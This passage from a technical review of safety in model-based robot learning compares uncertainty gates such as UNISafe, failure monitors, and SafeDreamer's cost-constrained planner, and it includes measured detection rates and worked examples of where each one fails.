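The simplest remedy is to search less, with fewer candidates, fewer rounds or less weight on the highest scores. Bakshi and Bose tested a rule that sets this weight by testing the reward model on 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. The more pairs the model orders incorrectly, the less weight the rule puts on the highest scores. On the drawer and plate tasks, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs of each and kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on average. But the rule also limited the search on a window-opening task where searching harder would have helped.

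The correct order in these results came from the simulator's true returns, which a real robot doesn't have. A person can rank the pairs instead, but their rankings can't reveal mistakes they share with the model. When the researcher whose judgements had trained the reward model ranked the pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs, compared with all ten when the other researcher ranked them.

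Another option is to keep plans close to the training data. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) compare a planner that exploits model errors to a statistical model that fits noise. They restrict the plans it considers in three ways, each of which reduced the problem. But in Bakshi and Bose's study, hard search still lowered returns on most tasks, even though the planner already drew its candidates around an imitating policy. Reducing the noise in the candidates removed the drop on HalfCheetah but not on other tasks.

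A designer could also keep some networks out of the search and use them only to check the chosen plan. The search can't select for those networks' individual errors, so their predictions should reveal when a plan scored well because of errors specific to the other networks. The held-out networks would still share any error that comes from the data or the common design. And if the planner keeps searching until a plan passes their check, they become part of the search and are no longer independent.

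An outside source of truth avoids that problem but can require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used two independent measures of quality to derive a guaranteed limit on how far search can inflate a score. With 80 pairs of examples, the limit was valid but too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

Bakshi and Bose found that new data on the planner's own behaviour helped most. When they used half of their 500 judgements on clips of that behaviour, the return under hard search on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty on disagreement raised it to 975, about the same as with 2,000 judgements of the original recordings and above the imitating policy's 898.

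The same approach should work for a world model if the robot executes some of the planner's plans and the designer retrains the model on the results. But the most informative plans are those the model may be wrong about, and executing them can cause the accidents that the gate is meant to prevent. Using a simulator or a padded test area makes this safer, though a simulator can only correct errors that it doesn't share with the model.

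## Measured results: how often gates catch bad predictions

The most complete measurements come from UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' system for overriding a robot's unsafe actions. They tested it on a simulated car, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm, and counted accidents as well as alarms. Other studies are hard to compare with it because some count unfamiliar inputs, some wrong predictions and others failed tasks.

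### How UNISafe overrides a robot

UNISafe works with any *task policy*, the controller or human operator that does the job. A classifier trained on recordings with labelled accidents marks some of the world model's latent states as failures. The uncertainty score u is the Jensen-Rényi divergence between the predictions of five or ten small, separate networks. Any transition with a score above the calibrated threshold τ also counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks harmless.

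A single safety margin combines the two kinds of failure:

margin = min{known margin, κ × (τ − u)}

The known margin is negative when the classifier detects a failure, and κ is a positive constant. If the known margin is 0.8, κ is 1, τ is 0.5 and u is 0.9, the second term is −0.4. The margin is then −0.4, so the step counts as a failure even though the classifier detected no failure.

To act while the robot can still avoid the failure, the filter learns a safety value V for each state:

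V(state) = min{margin(state), V(best next state)}

The best next state is the one that follows the safest available action, so V is the smallest margin the robot will meet if it always acts as safely as possible. If a car has a margin of 0.5 now but every way of steering leads to a margin of −0.2 or less a moment later, V is at most −0.2 and the car can no longer avoid the failure.

UNISafe learns V and a fallback policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts in the world model. While the robot runs, the fallback policy replaces a proposed action if the action's uncertainty exceeds τ or if V is too low in the predicted next state. Under an additional rule, the robot halts and requests human help if the fallback policy's action is also too uncertain.

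### A danger missing from the training data

The simulated car moves at 1 m/s and can go straight, turn left or turn right. It fails if it strays more than 0.6 m from the middle of its area. None of the 1,000 training trajectories enters this failure region, so only the uncertainty score can reveal it. Seo and colleagues used the car's true equations of motion to calculate which positions and headings are safe, and compared the result with the learned V.

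They treat "safe" as the positive class. The true positive rate is therefore the share of safe states that V accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of unsafe states that V recognises. They calibrated one threshold and then moved it by 0.3 in each direction:

| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
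| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |

At the calibrated threshold, the miss rate is 5% and the false alarm rate is 7%. Lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms, but raising it by 0.3 increases the miss rate to 57%. The car's ensemble has ten networks, so if they predict equal noise, the score cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3. A designer who set the threshold by eye could easily be off by 0.3, which is only about an eighth of that range.

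These rates measure the accuracy of the final safety judgement, not the detection of out-of-distribution predictions. A state counts as unsafe when the car is too close to the edge to turn away, even if the world model predicts the next step perfectly. The test also suits an uncertainty gate unusually well because the training data leaves out the failure region, so unfamiliar and dangerous states largely overlap.

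Seo and colleagues repeated the test with other uncertainty scores, calibrating each on the same held-out data. They also let each learned policy drive the car and counted the runs that stayed safe:

| Score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states recognised | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Variance of the means | 88.8% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted variance | 78.5% | 88.1% | 79.0% |
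| Density of state and action | 98.1% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Density of predicted state alone | 99.3% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

The variance of the means and the density of state and action have almost the same *balanced accuracy* (the average of the first two columns), at about 93%. But the variance kept the car safe in far more runs. This is probably because the density score led V to accept 12% of unsafe states, and a car that chooses an action every 0.05 seconds has many chances to enter one of them.

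In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit it. UNISafe wrongly accepted 5% of unsafe states. LatentSafe, a filter that uses the same kind of world model and classifier but no uncertainty score, accepted 30%. UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs from 181 difficult starting positions, where the car pointed towards the obstacle, compared with 63% for LatentSafe. But across all roughly 10,000 possible starts, the rates were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe, so the uncertainty score helped only in the difficult cases.

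In the obstacle test, Seo and colleagues also had to use the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area. Driving there was safe but unfamiliar, and penalising it would have discouraged the car from avoiding the obstacle. A robot with only its camera and world model could not make this correction.

The uncertainty score helped less as the training data covered more accidents. With no random trajectories, balanced accuracy was 84% for UNISafe and 50% for LatentSafe, which is no better than guessing. With 50 random trajectories, the figures were 93% and 84%. With 500 or more, both filters reached 97%.

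### Pulling a block from a stack

The next test used a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The 3,000 training trajectories included both successes and failures. Each filter then supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starting conditions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
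|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

UNISafe with the Jensen-Rényi divergence halved the failure rate compared with no filter. It prevented ten more failures per 100 attempts than LatentSafe, but only about four of those ten attempts succeeded, and the rest ran out of time.

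The variance of the means, which Seo and colleagues label total uncertainty, had the lowest failure rate. Its lead of two percentage points could be chance, and it left more than three times as many attempts unfinished. The divergence was therefore a better compromise, although it did not result in fewer accidents. A warehouse might accept leaving 28% of attempts unfinished to prevent a dangerous accident, but probably not to prevent a toppled stack.

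The filter trained only on successes treats every accident as unfamiliar, so it is the closest test of an uncertainty gate alone. It reduced failures from 41% to 28%, about as much as LatentSafe did by learning from known accidents. Using both uncertainty and known accidents worked better than using either alone, although the successes-only filter also had half as much training data.

Seo and colleagues built a filter from COMBO, a method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. The filter overrode 55% of a robot arm's actions, but the arm still failed in 41% of attempts, as often as with no filter.

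They also tried a second task policy, which imitated 200 safe demonstrations, and a harder version of the task in which the size, weight and friction of the blocks varied:

| Task policy and blocks | Failures, no filter | Failures, LatentSafe | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitating, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
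| Reward-trained, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitating, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

UNISafe reduced failures in all four cases. The imitating policy failed more often with LatentSafe than alone, which suggests that some of LatentSafe's overrides were unsafe. Even with UNISafe, the imitating policy failed in almost a third of attempts on the varied blocks.

A penalty during training did not make a run-time filter unnecessary. Seo and colleagues trained another task policy in the world model and subtracted half of the divergence from its reward at each step. Without a filter, this policy failed in 63% of attempts with standard blocks and 95% with varied ones. Adding UNISafe lowered the rates to 26% and 36%. They tried only one penalty size, so a policy with a better-tuned penalty might have failed less often without the filter.

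### Fifty failures replayed in Jenga

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and put it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 480 successful trajectories, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. They then replayed the commands from 50 trajectories that had knocked the tower down, using a filter that could override them. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe.

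Seo and colleagues gave LatentSafe a larger safety margin because its values were too optimistic. It intervened when V fell to 0.2, compared with 0.05 for UNISafe. This should have helped LatentSafe by making it act earlier, so the difference in margins doesn't explain the gap.

All 50 trajectories were failures, so the test can't measure a false alarm rate. UNISafe overrode 19% of actions, but nobody knows how many overrides were necessary. The commands were also recorded, so they didn't change when the filter intervened. A person or planner that kept trying other ways to pull the block might find an unsafe action that UNISafe accepts.

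Seo and colleagues do not claim that UNISafe prevents every failure. The conformal guarantee does not cover the learned filter as a whole. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions. Because the ensemble is separate from the world model, its members may make similar predictions for a transition that the world model gets wrong.

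### Gates on other learned models

To measure whether a gate catches wrong predictions, researchers need to compare its alarms with the errors that follow. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, made this comparison for a neural network that predicts where other drivers will go. Their gate measures the variance among the final positions that five networks predict. If it is too high, the system switches to a simpler predictor, which assumes that drivers follow the road, make progress and avoid collisions.

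They tested three changes: exits from a roundabout that the training data lacked, new maps, and noise in the recorded positions. On the changed data, the ensemble gate correctly judged whether the network would make a large error in 82% to 83% of cases. The networks often agreed on the same wrong path. Average errors, in metres, show what this meant for the combined system:

| Change | Network only | Simple predictor only | Ensemble gate | Error classifier |
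|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 2.96 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| New maps | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Noise | 7.09 | 1.04 | 2.27 | 1.06 |

The gate removed more than half of the network's average error on new exits and about two thirds of it under noise, but always using the simple predictor would have been more accurate in both cases. The gate was still useful on familiar data, where the network was more accurate than the simple predictor and the gate added at most 0.04 m to the network's average error.

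Sun and colleagues trained the error classifier in the last column to recognise predictions with unusually large errors, not to measure uncertainty, using examples from the network's own training data. Its accuracy on the changed data was 85% to 99%, apparently because it had learned signs of a bad prediction that also applied there, such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. It could still miss a wrong path that looks plausible.

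These results are for basic networks that predict people's movements, not the effects of a robot's own actions. They may not carry over to a planner that searches for errors in its model.

Two studies of agents without world models tested unfamiliar inputs instead and reached different conclusions about ensembles. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) used ten output heads that estimate the value of each action. It set the threshold one standard deviation above the average disagreement among the heads on the training data. If disagreement followed a bell curve, the gate would flag about 16% of familiar inputs.

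In one task, Sedlmeier and colleagues had an agent find its way through two rooms on a grid. They moved the start and goal further from their training positions and measured the *F1 score*, which is high only if the gate catches most unfamiliar inputs and most of its alarms are correct. With ensembles, the score was 0.674 for the smallest change and reached 0.958 for a much larger one. With dropout, it ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 and had no clear relation to the size of the change.

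The low score for the smallest change may be partly due to mislabeled layouts. The start and goal each had a range of five columns, and the change shifted both ranges by one column. If all positions are equally likely, 64% of the starting layouts labeled "unfamiliar" use a pair of columns that also occurs in training. A gate would be right to accept those layouts, but the test would count each acceptance as a miss.

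Charpentier and colleagues replaced the whole state with random noise, which seems like an easier change to detect. Ensembles and dropout still detected it poorly, while deep kernel learning and evidential networks did well. Both studies used a lunar landing task, so the choice of task doesn't fully explain why their results differ. Training may explain some of it. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid task, the gap in disagreement between familiar and unfamiliar inputs grew as training continued. In Charpentier and colleagues' study, the ensemble's uncertainty did not settle even on its own training task, which would make unfamiliar inputs harder to pick out.

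### Monitors that detect failed tasks

Many recent monitors for robot arms are designed to detect task failures, whatever the cause. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes one that still relies on model uncertainty. Its world model makes predictions in the compressed representation of Nvidia's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained vision model, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted uncertainty exceeds a conformal threshold. The tests included a dataset of two-armed robots handling cables. The monitor had a failure detection rate 3.8% better than the next-best learned method's and used about a twentieth as many trainable parameters. This supports using a world model's uncertainty to detect failures, but a relative gain doesn't show how many failures the monitor missed.

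An uncertainty score doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so it can stay low even when the model confidently predicted that a gripper would hold a needle and the next image shows the gripper dropping it. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) makes this point after comparing several scores from the same world model. The choice of score affected the results. Measuring the distance from one predicted outcome can instead penalise a normal outcome because it differs from the prediction.

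*Foresight* (2026) feeds a world model's predicted latent states into a detector trained on recordings labelled only as successes or failures, instead of using uncertainty estimates. The method worked in simulation and on real robots, particularly on longer tasks, but running a large pretrained world model may be too slow for robots that must react quickly.

Some monitors have been tested on real robots, with detections and false alarms counted separately, though the samples are small. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials in which a robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The monitor never triggered an unnecessary recovery. With only 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures.

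*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) monitors the internal activity of a robot's policy. On a real task at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successful attempts. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, which could be enough time to halt a slow arm.

Detecting failures on real robots can be much harder than these results suggest. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks relationships between the objects that matter to a task instead of the whole scene. Across three real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 73.4%, versus 65.2% for the best alternative. The paper's introduction notes that general measures of unfamiliarity or uncertainty can miss a small mistake in how the robot handles an object.

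The results below come from different tasks and use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only Sun and colleagues counted wrong predictions directly.

| Study | What the test counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues, grid task | Unfamiliar input | Ensemble F1 score from 0.674 to 0.958 |
| Charpentier and colleagues, random noise | Unfamiliar input | Poor detection by ensembles |
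| Sun and colleagues, changed driving data | Wrong prediction | 82% to 83% of ensemble decisions correct |
| Seo and colleagues, first car test | Dangerous outcome | 95% of unsafe states recognised, 7% of safe states rejected |
| Seo and colleagues, Jenga | Dangerous outcome | Tower stayed up in 92% of replayed failures |
| *RoboMonitor*, reel packing | Failed task | 15 of 18 failures detected, no false recoveries |
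| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, stove | Failed task | 8 of 11 failures detected, 1 false alarm in 8 successes |
| *RAFAIL*, three real tasks | Failed task | Balanced accuracy of 73.4% |

### Which changes gates catch and miss

Gates based on disagreement tend to catch large changes that are visible in the model's input. They are less reliable when the change is small or hidden, or when each observation still looks normal.

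In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of policies to insert a needle into artificial tissue in a surgical simulation. When the policies disagree too much, a gate is meant to hand control back to the surgeon. When the researchers moved the camera to a poor viewing angle, the gate flagged the change throughout the run. A dropped needle may have been the more urgent problem, but when the robot dropped it at step 8, the gate did not react until step 30, possibly because the tissue or the robot's arm hid most of the needle from the camera.

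The gate often raised no alarm when Empleo and colleagues moved the tissue before the needle went in. This was usually correct, since the training data contained many tissue positions and the policy could adjust to the new one. The gate did raise an alarm when they moved the tissue after insertion, a situation missing from the training data. However, for each kind of change, the detector used the highest uncertainty across all runs, so the results don't show how often it would raise an alarm in a single run.

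UNISafe also accepted some harmless changes. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Seo and colleagues give these as examples and do not report how often the robot halted correctly.

Other changes leave every observation looking normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning, includes a test in which the agent receives its observations up to ten steps late. Each delayed observation is an ordinary state, so a detector that checks states one at a time finds nothing unusual. But a robot that steers by its position several steps ago may hit a wall. Noise in an agent's actions can also be difficult to detect, and it was the hardest change for all four uncertainty methods in Charpentier and colleagues' study.

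A disagreement gate can also fail to detect a change in the environment's dynamics at first. If a robot's camera can't distinguish ice from a dry floor, the disagreement score can't change until sliding has put the robot in an unusual state.

Detecting a change such as ice sooner requires comparing each prediction with what happened next. Sun and colleagues tested such a check on their driving data. With five time steps of another car's movement, the check was right about 85% to 95% of the network's predictions on changed data, but only 52% to 75% on familiar data. With all 30 steps, it was always right, but by then the predicted movement was over.

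Researchers have also built tests specifically for changed dynamics. *DEEDEE* (2025) evaluates detectors on episodes in which an anomaly begins partway through, and counts every later transition as out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) measures how long detectors take to respond and how often they raise false alarms. How far ahead a detector predicts affects which kinds of anomaly it can catch and how quickly it catches them.

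Such tests can overstate a detector's performance if its score rises during an episode even when nothing has changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore also runs each detector on normal episodes and subtracts the apparent success there. Suppose a detector has an area under the curve of 0.80 with the anomaly and 0.65 without it. The corrected value is 0.80 − 0.65 + 0.5 = 0.65, where 0.5 is the value expected from guessing.

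Even a perfect comparison of predictions with outcomes can detect the first error only after it happens, which is too late if that error is a dropped load or a collision.

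## How SafeDreamer plans under a cost limit

An uncertainty gate can't stop damage that the model predicts with confidence. To prevent such damage, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a damage measure and a damage limit to an agent with a world model. The agent predicts how many violations each plan will cause and prefers plans that stay under the limit.

### Maximising reward under a constraint

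A *cost* is a number that the agent receives, alongside the reward, at each step in which it breaks a rule chosen by the designer. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step in which the car hits something or leaves the road. In a racing game, they assign a cost of 1 to each step in which a wheel skids, so a car that leaves the track without skidding receives no cost.

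A *constrained Markov decision process* adds such a cost, and a limit b on it, to an ordinary decision problem. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ b,

where J_R is the expected sum of rewards over time and J_C is the expected sum of costs. Both sums give later steps slightly less weight.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still have many violations in some episodes. If 95 of 100 episodes have no violations and the other five have 40 each, the average is 2 (ignoring the weights), which satisfies a limit of 2.

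SafeDreamer can't try out every policy in the real environment, so it has to use its world model instead. The constraint then applies to the cost the model predicts, and a policy that satisfies it in the model can still violate it in the real environment.

### A price on cost

A *Lagrange multiplier* turns the constraint into a price. Instead of maximising reward under a separate limit, the agent maximises

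J_R − λ × (J_C − b),

where λ is the multiplier. MOPO's penalty has a similar form, but it charges for uncertainty at a fixed rate. Here the agent pays for cost, and the rate changes during training.

Suppose a robot can take a fast route with a reward of 20 and a cost of 10, or a slow route with a reward of 14 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 2.

| Price λ | Score of the fast route | Score of the slow route | Choice |
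|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 16 | 14.5 | Fast |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | Slow |

The choice changes when λ passes about 0.67. To find a suitable price, the training algorithm adjusts it after observing or predicting the cost:

λ_next = λ + μ × (J_C − b), but never less than 0,

where μ is the step size. With μ = 0.1, the fast route exceeds the limit by 8, so one update raises the price from 0 to 0.8 and the robot switches to the slow route. That route is 1 below the limit, so the price then falls by 0.1 per update. After two updates it is 0.6, and the robot returns to the fast route. A price can therefore swing back and forth, and the robot breaks the limit each time it falls too far.

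Inaccurate cost estimates make the Lagrangian penalty less effective. Huang and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods without a world model do poorly when the cost limit is close to zero, and they attribute this to errors in the network that estimates future cost. Planning with a model can miss a danger that appears only after a short rollout ends. SafeDreamer combines planning with a Lagrangian method so that each can make up for some of the other's errors.

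### The world model and its critics

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, an agent that trains a policy on imagined rollouts in latent space. Its latent state combines a memory of earlier steps with a compressed code for the current observation. From this state, the world model predicts the observation, the reward and the cost, which DreamerV3 does not predict separately.

SafeDreamer also has two *critics*, networks that estimate the total reward or cost from a given state onwards. A rollout of 15 steps can't include a collision at step 40, but the cost critic may have learned that states like the last one in the rollout often lead to collisions. The long-term cost estimate combines the predicted costs along the rollout with the critic's estimates:

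C_long(s_t) = C(s_t) + γ × [0.05 × V(s_t+1) + 0.95 × C_long(s_t+1)].

C is the predicted cost of a single state and V is the cost critic's estimate. At the end of the rollout, C_long equals V. The discount factor γ is 0.997.

Cost is hard to learn because violations are rare and unevenly distributed in the training data. Huang and colleagues found that giving unsafe steps more weight in training could help reduce violations, though they recommend tuning the weight for each environment. When they stopped training the model to reconstruct its observations in one navigation task, the cost no longer fell. They suggest that preserving the image more accurately in the latent state also improves cost predictions.

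### How the planner searches

SafeDreamer searches using the *constrained cross-entropy method*, which Wen and Topcu developed for training policies (*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). It differs from the ordinary cross-entropy method in how it chooses which candidates to keep. If enough candidates satisfy the constraint, it discards those that don't and ranks the remaining ones by reward. If too few do, it ignores reward and keeps the candidates that come closest to satisfying the constraint.

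Wen and Topcu give constraints priority because a policy with slightly less than the best reward is usually acceptable, while even a small safety violation can have serious consequences. Their method doesn't need a safe policy to start from. When every early candidate breaks the limit, the search first seeks lower cost and only then higher reward.

SafeDreamer applies this method to sequences of actions. For each decision in a task with camera images, the planner does the following:

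1. It encodes the latest image into a latent state.
2. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell curve.
3. It runs each sequence through the world model and predicts the rewards and costs.
4. It checks each plan's predicted cost against the limit.
5. If at least a set number of plans pass, it ranks those by predicted return. Otherwise, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
6. It fits a new bell curve to the top plans and repeats steps 2 to 5, for six rounds in total.
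7. It draws one sequence from the last bell curve and executes the first action.

Each decision therefore requires 3,000 rollouts, or 45,000 individual predictions, a little over a third as many predictions as PlaNet makes. In tasks where the robot receives a list of measurements instead of images, the planner adds 25 sequences per round from a policy trained only for reward. These help the search find rewarding plans sooner but must pass the same cost test.

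The planner doesn't run the cost test on the sequence it draws in the last step. Suppose half of the top plans steer left around a pillar and half steer right. Their average goes straight into the pillar, even though each of those plans was safe. The search will often settle on one side within six rounds, but the algorithm doesn't check that it has. Wen and Topcu's proof of convergence is little help here because it covers the search's behavior in the long run, not after six rounds with predicted costs.

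### The cost test in numbers

The limit b applies to a whole episode, but each plan covers only 15 steps. The planner therefore assumes that the predicted cost will continue at the same rate for the rest of the episode. If J_H is the predicted cost over H steps and L is the length of the episode, a plan passes when

(J_H / H) × L < b.

With b = 2, H = 15 and L = 1,000, J_H must be below 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03, or an average of 0.002 per step.

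It is unclear whether L is 1,000 or 250. Huang and colleagues call L the episode length, and their test episodes last 1,000 steps, which gives a threshold of 0.03. But the robot repeats each action four times, so it makes only 250 decisions per episode, and in their pseudocode it takes a new action at each of the L steps. If L counts decisions, the threshold is 0.12.

| Predicted cost over 15 steps | Scaled cost, L = 1,000 | Scaled cost, L = 250 |
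|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.0, passes | 0.25, passes |
| 0.05 | 3.3, fails | 0.83, passes |
| 0.15 | 10, fails | 2.5, fails |
| 1 | 67, fails | 17, fails |

The second row could describe a plan with a 5% chance of one collision, which the planner would accept or reject depending on L. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms from the same research group, contains a related planner that multiplies the predicted cost by 1,000 and divides it by the horizon. This is a hint, but it doesn't settle the question, because that planner is not SafeDreamer's and may run without repeated actions. If SafeDreamer's cost model predicts the total cost for all four repetitions of an action, the consistent multiplier would be 250, and 1,000 would make the test four times too strict.

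With either value, the test is much stricter about the near future than a limit of 2 per episode suggests. An episode with one collision would meet the limit, but a plan fails by a wide margin if the model predicts one certain collision, because the scaling assumes that collisions will continue at a rate of one every 15 steps.

The scaling can also let through a plan that leads to a violation later. If a plan takes the robot into a corner where a moving obstacle will trap it after 20 decisions, the predicted cost over the first 15 may be zero, so the plan passes. By the time the collision falls within those 15 decisions, the robot may be unable to avoid it. And because the test starts afresh at each decision, a robot that has already used up its limit of 2 earlier in the episode faces the same threshold as one with no violations.

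### Why the limit is 2 and not zero

Although Huang and colleagues want a robot with almost no violations, they set the limit to 2.0 rather than zero in tasks with camera images, because the cost model is slightly wrong even in safe states. For example, it may predict a cost of 0.001 per step for a robot on an empty floor. With L = 1,000, that scales up to 1.0 per episode, which is within the limit of 2.0. With a limit of zero, every plan might fail, and the planner would then always minimise cost without regard to its task.

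The limit of 2 therefore serves partly as an allowance for errors in the cost model. It prevents false alarms when the model overestimates the cost of a safe plan, but a higher limit also makes a dangerous plan more likely to pass when the model underestimates its cost. The allowance also has to suit the particular cost model. If the error in safe states were 0.003 per step, the scaled cost would be 3.0 and every plan would fail again.

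A limit of 2 is still strict compared with the field's usual 25. With L = 1,000, a limit of 25 would allow plans with a predicted cost of up to 0.375 over 15 steps, which could mean a more than one-in-three chance of a collision. Huang and colleagues tried several limits in two navigation tasks, using a version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy instead of planning. Lower limits brought the real cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward.

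When the robot receives measurements instead of images, SafeDreamer calculates the cost from the predicted measurements, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than using the cost model directly. Huang and colleagues set the limit to zero in those tasks. As written, their test requires a cost below the limit, so it would reject even a plan with a predicted cost of exactly zero. Their code presumably accepts a cost equal to the limit, as the related planner in OmniSafe does.

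### Three variants

Huang and colleagues describe three versions of SafeDreamer, which differ in whether the agent searches for a plan at each decision and in where the penalty on cost applies.

| Variant | How the agent chooses an action | How it takes cost into account |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP (online safety-reward planning) | Search at every decision | Cost test |
| OSRP-Lag | Search at every decision | Cost test and a price on long-term cost |
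| BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) | Trained policy, without a search | Price on cost during training |

OSRP follows the seven steps above. It uses the costs predicted within the 15 steps and leaves out the cost critic, whose errors could distort the test.

OSRP-Lag uses the same test but ranks the passing plans by J_R − λ × J_C, where J_C is the long-term estimate that includes the critic. This is meant to catch hazards beyond the end of the rollout. In the corner example, if the critic has learned that robots in corners often get hit, OSRP-Lag would rank the plan lower.

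After each episode, OSRP-Lag sets the penalty subtracted from a plan's score for each unit of predicted cost. It calculates the penalty from three quantities: the amount by which the real cost exceeded the limit (weighted 0.1), any rise since the previous episode (weighted 0.01), and a running total of such rises (also weighted 0.01). The penalty cannot exceed 0.1, and when the limit is 2, a single episode with a cost of 3 is enough to reach that maximum. Whether the penalty changes the robot's choice depends on the size of the rewards, and Huang and colleagues recommend adjusting the settings for new tasks.

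BSRP-Lag uses the world model to train a policy. It starts from recorded situations, lets the policy act in imagined 15-step rollouts, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward and incur less cost. The weight on cost rises when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. At run time, the model still encodes each observation into a latent state, but the agent doesn't imagine rollouts or apply the cost test. This makes decisions much faster, but, as with an uncertainty penalty during training, nothing checks the policy's actions once the robot is in use.

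No variant was best on every task. In a task with moving obstacles, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it could predict the obstacles' movements and react to them. In a task where the robot had to push a box, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. The two planning variants had trouble learning to do this, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the variants' rollouts were too short and too few. In a more crowded navigation task, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

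### What the planner does when no plan is safe

SafeDreamer, as published, plans with a single world model, and the only threshold in its search applies to predicted cost. It has no ensemble-disagreement gate. A search with a cost limit can also use an uncertainty estimate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, had already used an ensemble to account for model uncertainty in a similar search.

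SafeDreamer also has no rule for halting. Suppose the planner needs 50 plans that pass, and only 12 of the 500 do. It then ranks all 500 by predicted cost and samples the next round of plans around those with the lowest cost. This often works, because later rounds contain more low-cost plans. But if the lowest scaled cost after six rounds is still 40, twenty times the limit, the planner executes an action anyway.

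This rule made sense in Wen and Topcu's original setting, where candidates that broke the limit were intermediate steps in the search for a better policy. In SafeDreamer, the search ends after six rounds and the robot acts on the result, even if it breaks the limit.

Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost can be better than halting. A car that can't avoid every obstacle should probably steer towards the least harmful collision rather than freeze its controls. The planner may still choose to stand still if that has the lowest predicted cost. In MetaDrive, Huang and colleagues saw their trained policy wait when traffic ahead was dense and drive on when it cleared. The policy learned to wait from the predicted cost of driving into traffic, so it might not wait in front of a hazard for which the model predicts a low cost.

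The emergency rule also exposes the planner to errors in the cost model, because searching for the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. The planner could then choose a plan that looks safe only because of such an error.

### A hazard the cost model has not learned

Suppose a warehouse installs a glass door after SafeDreamer's training ends. The training data contains collisions with shelves and pillars but no glass. The direct route leads through the closed door and has a predicted return of 10, while a detour has a predicted return of 7.

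The cost model predicts the same cost for the door as for open space, 0.0005 per step. That is 0.0075 over 15 steps, or 0.5 when scaled to an episode of 1,000 steps, so the direct route easily passes the test. OSRP chooses it because it has the higher return, and the robot drives into the glass.

The Lagrange multiplier in OSRP-Lag doesn't prevent the collision. If the long-term cost estimate for the direct route is 0.5 and the multiplier is at its maximum of 0.1, the route loses 0.05 points and still beats the detour by almost 3. The multiplier would have to be above 6 to change the choice, even if the detour had no predicted cost. A higher multiplier after the collision also has little effect, because it multiplies a predicted cost that is still close to zero.

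The cost model can also score a hazard correctly when the world model mispredicts where the robot will go. On an icy floor, the world model may predict that the robot will stop in front of a shelf. The cost model correctly gives that predicted state a low cost, but the real robot slides into the shelf.

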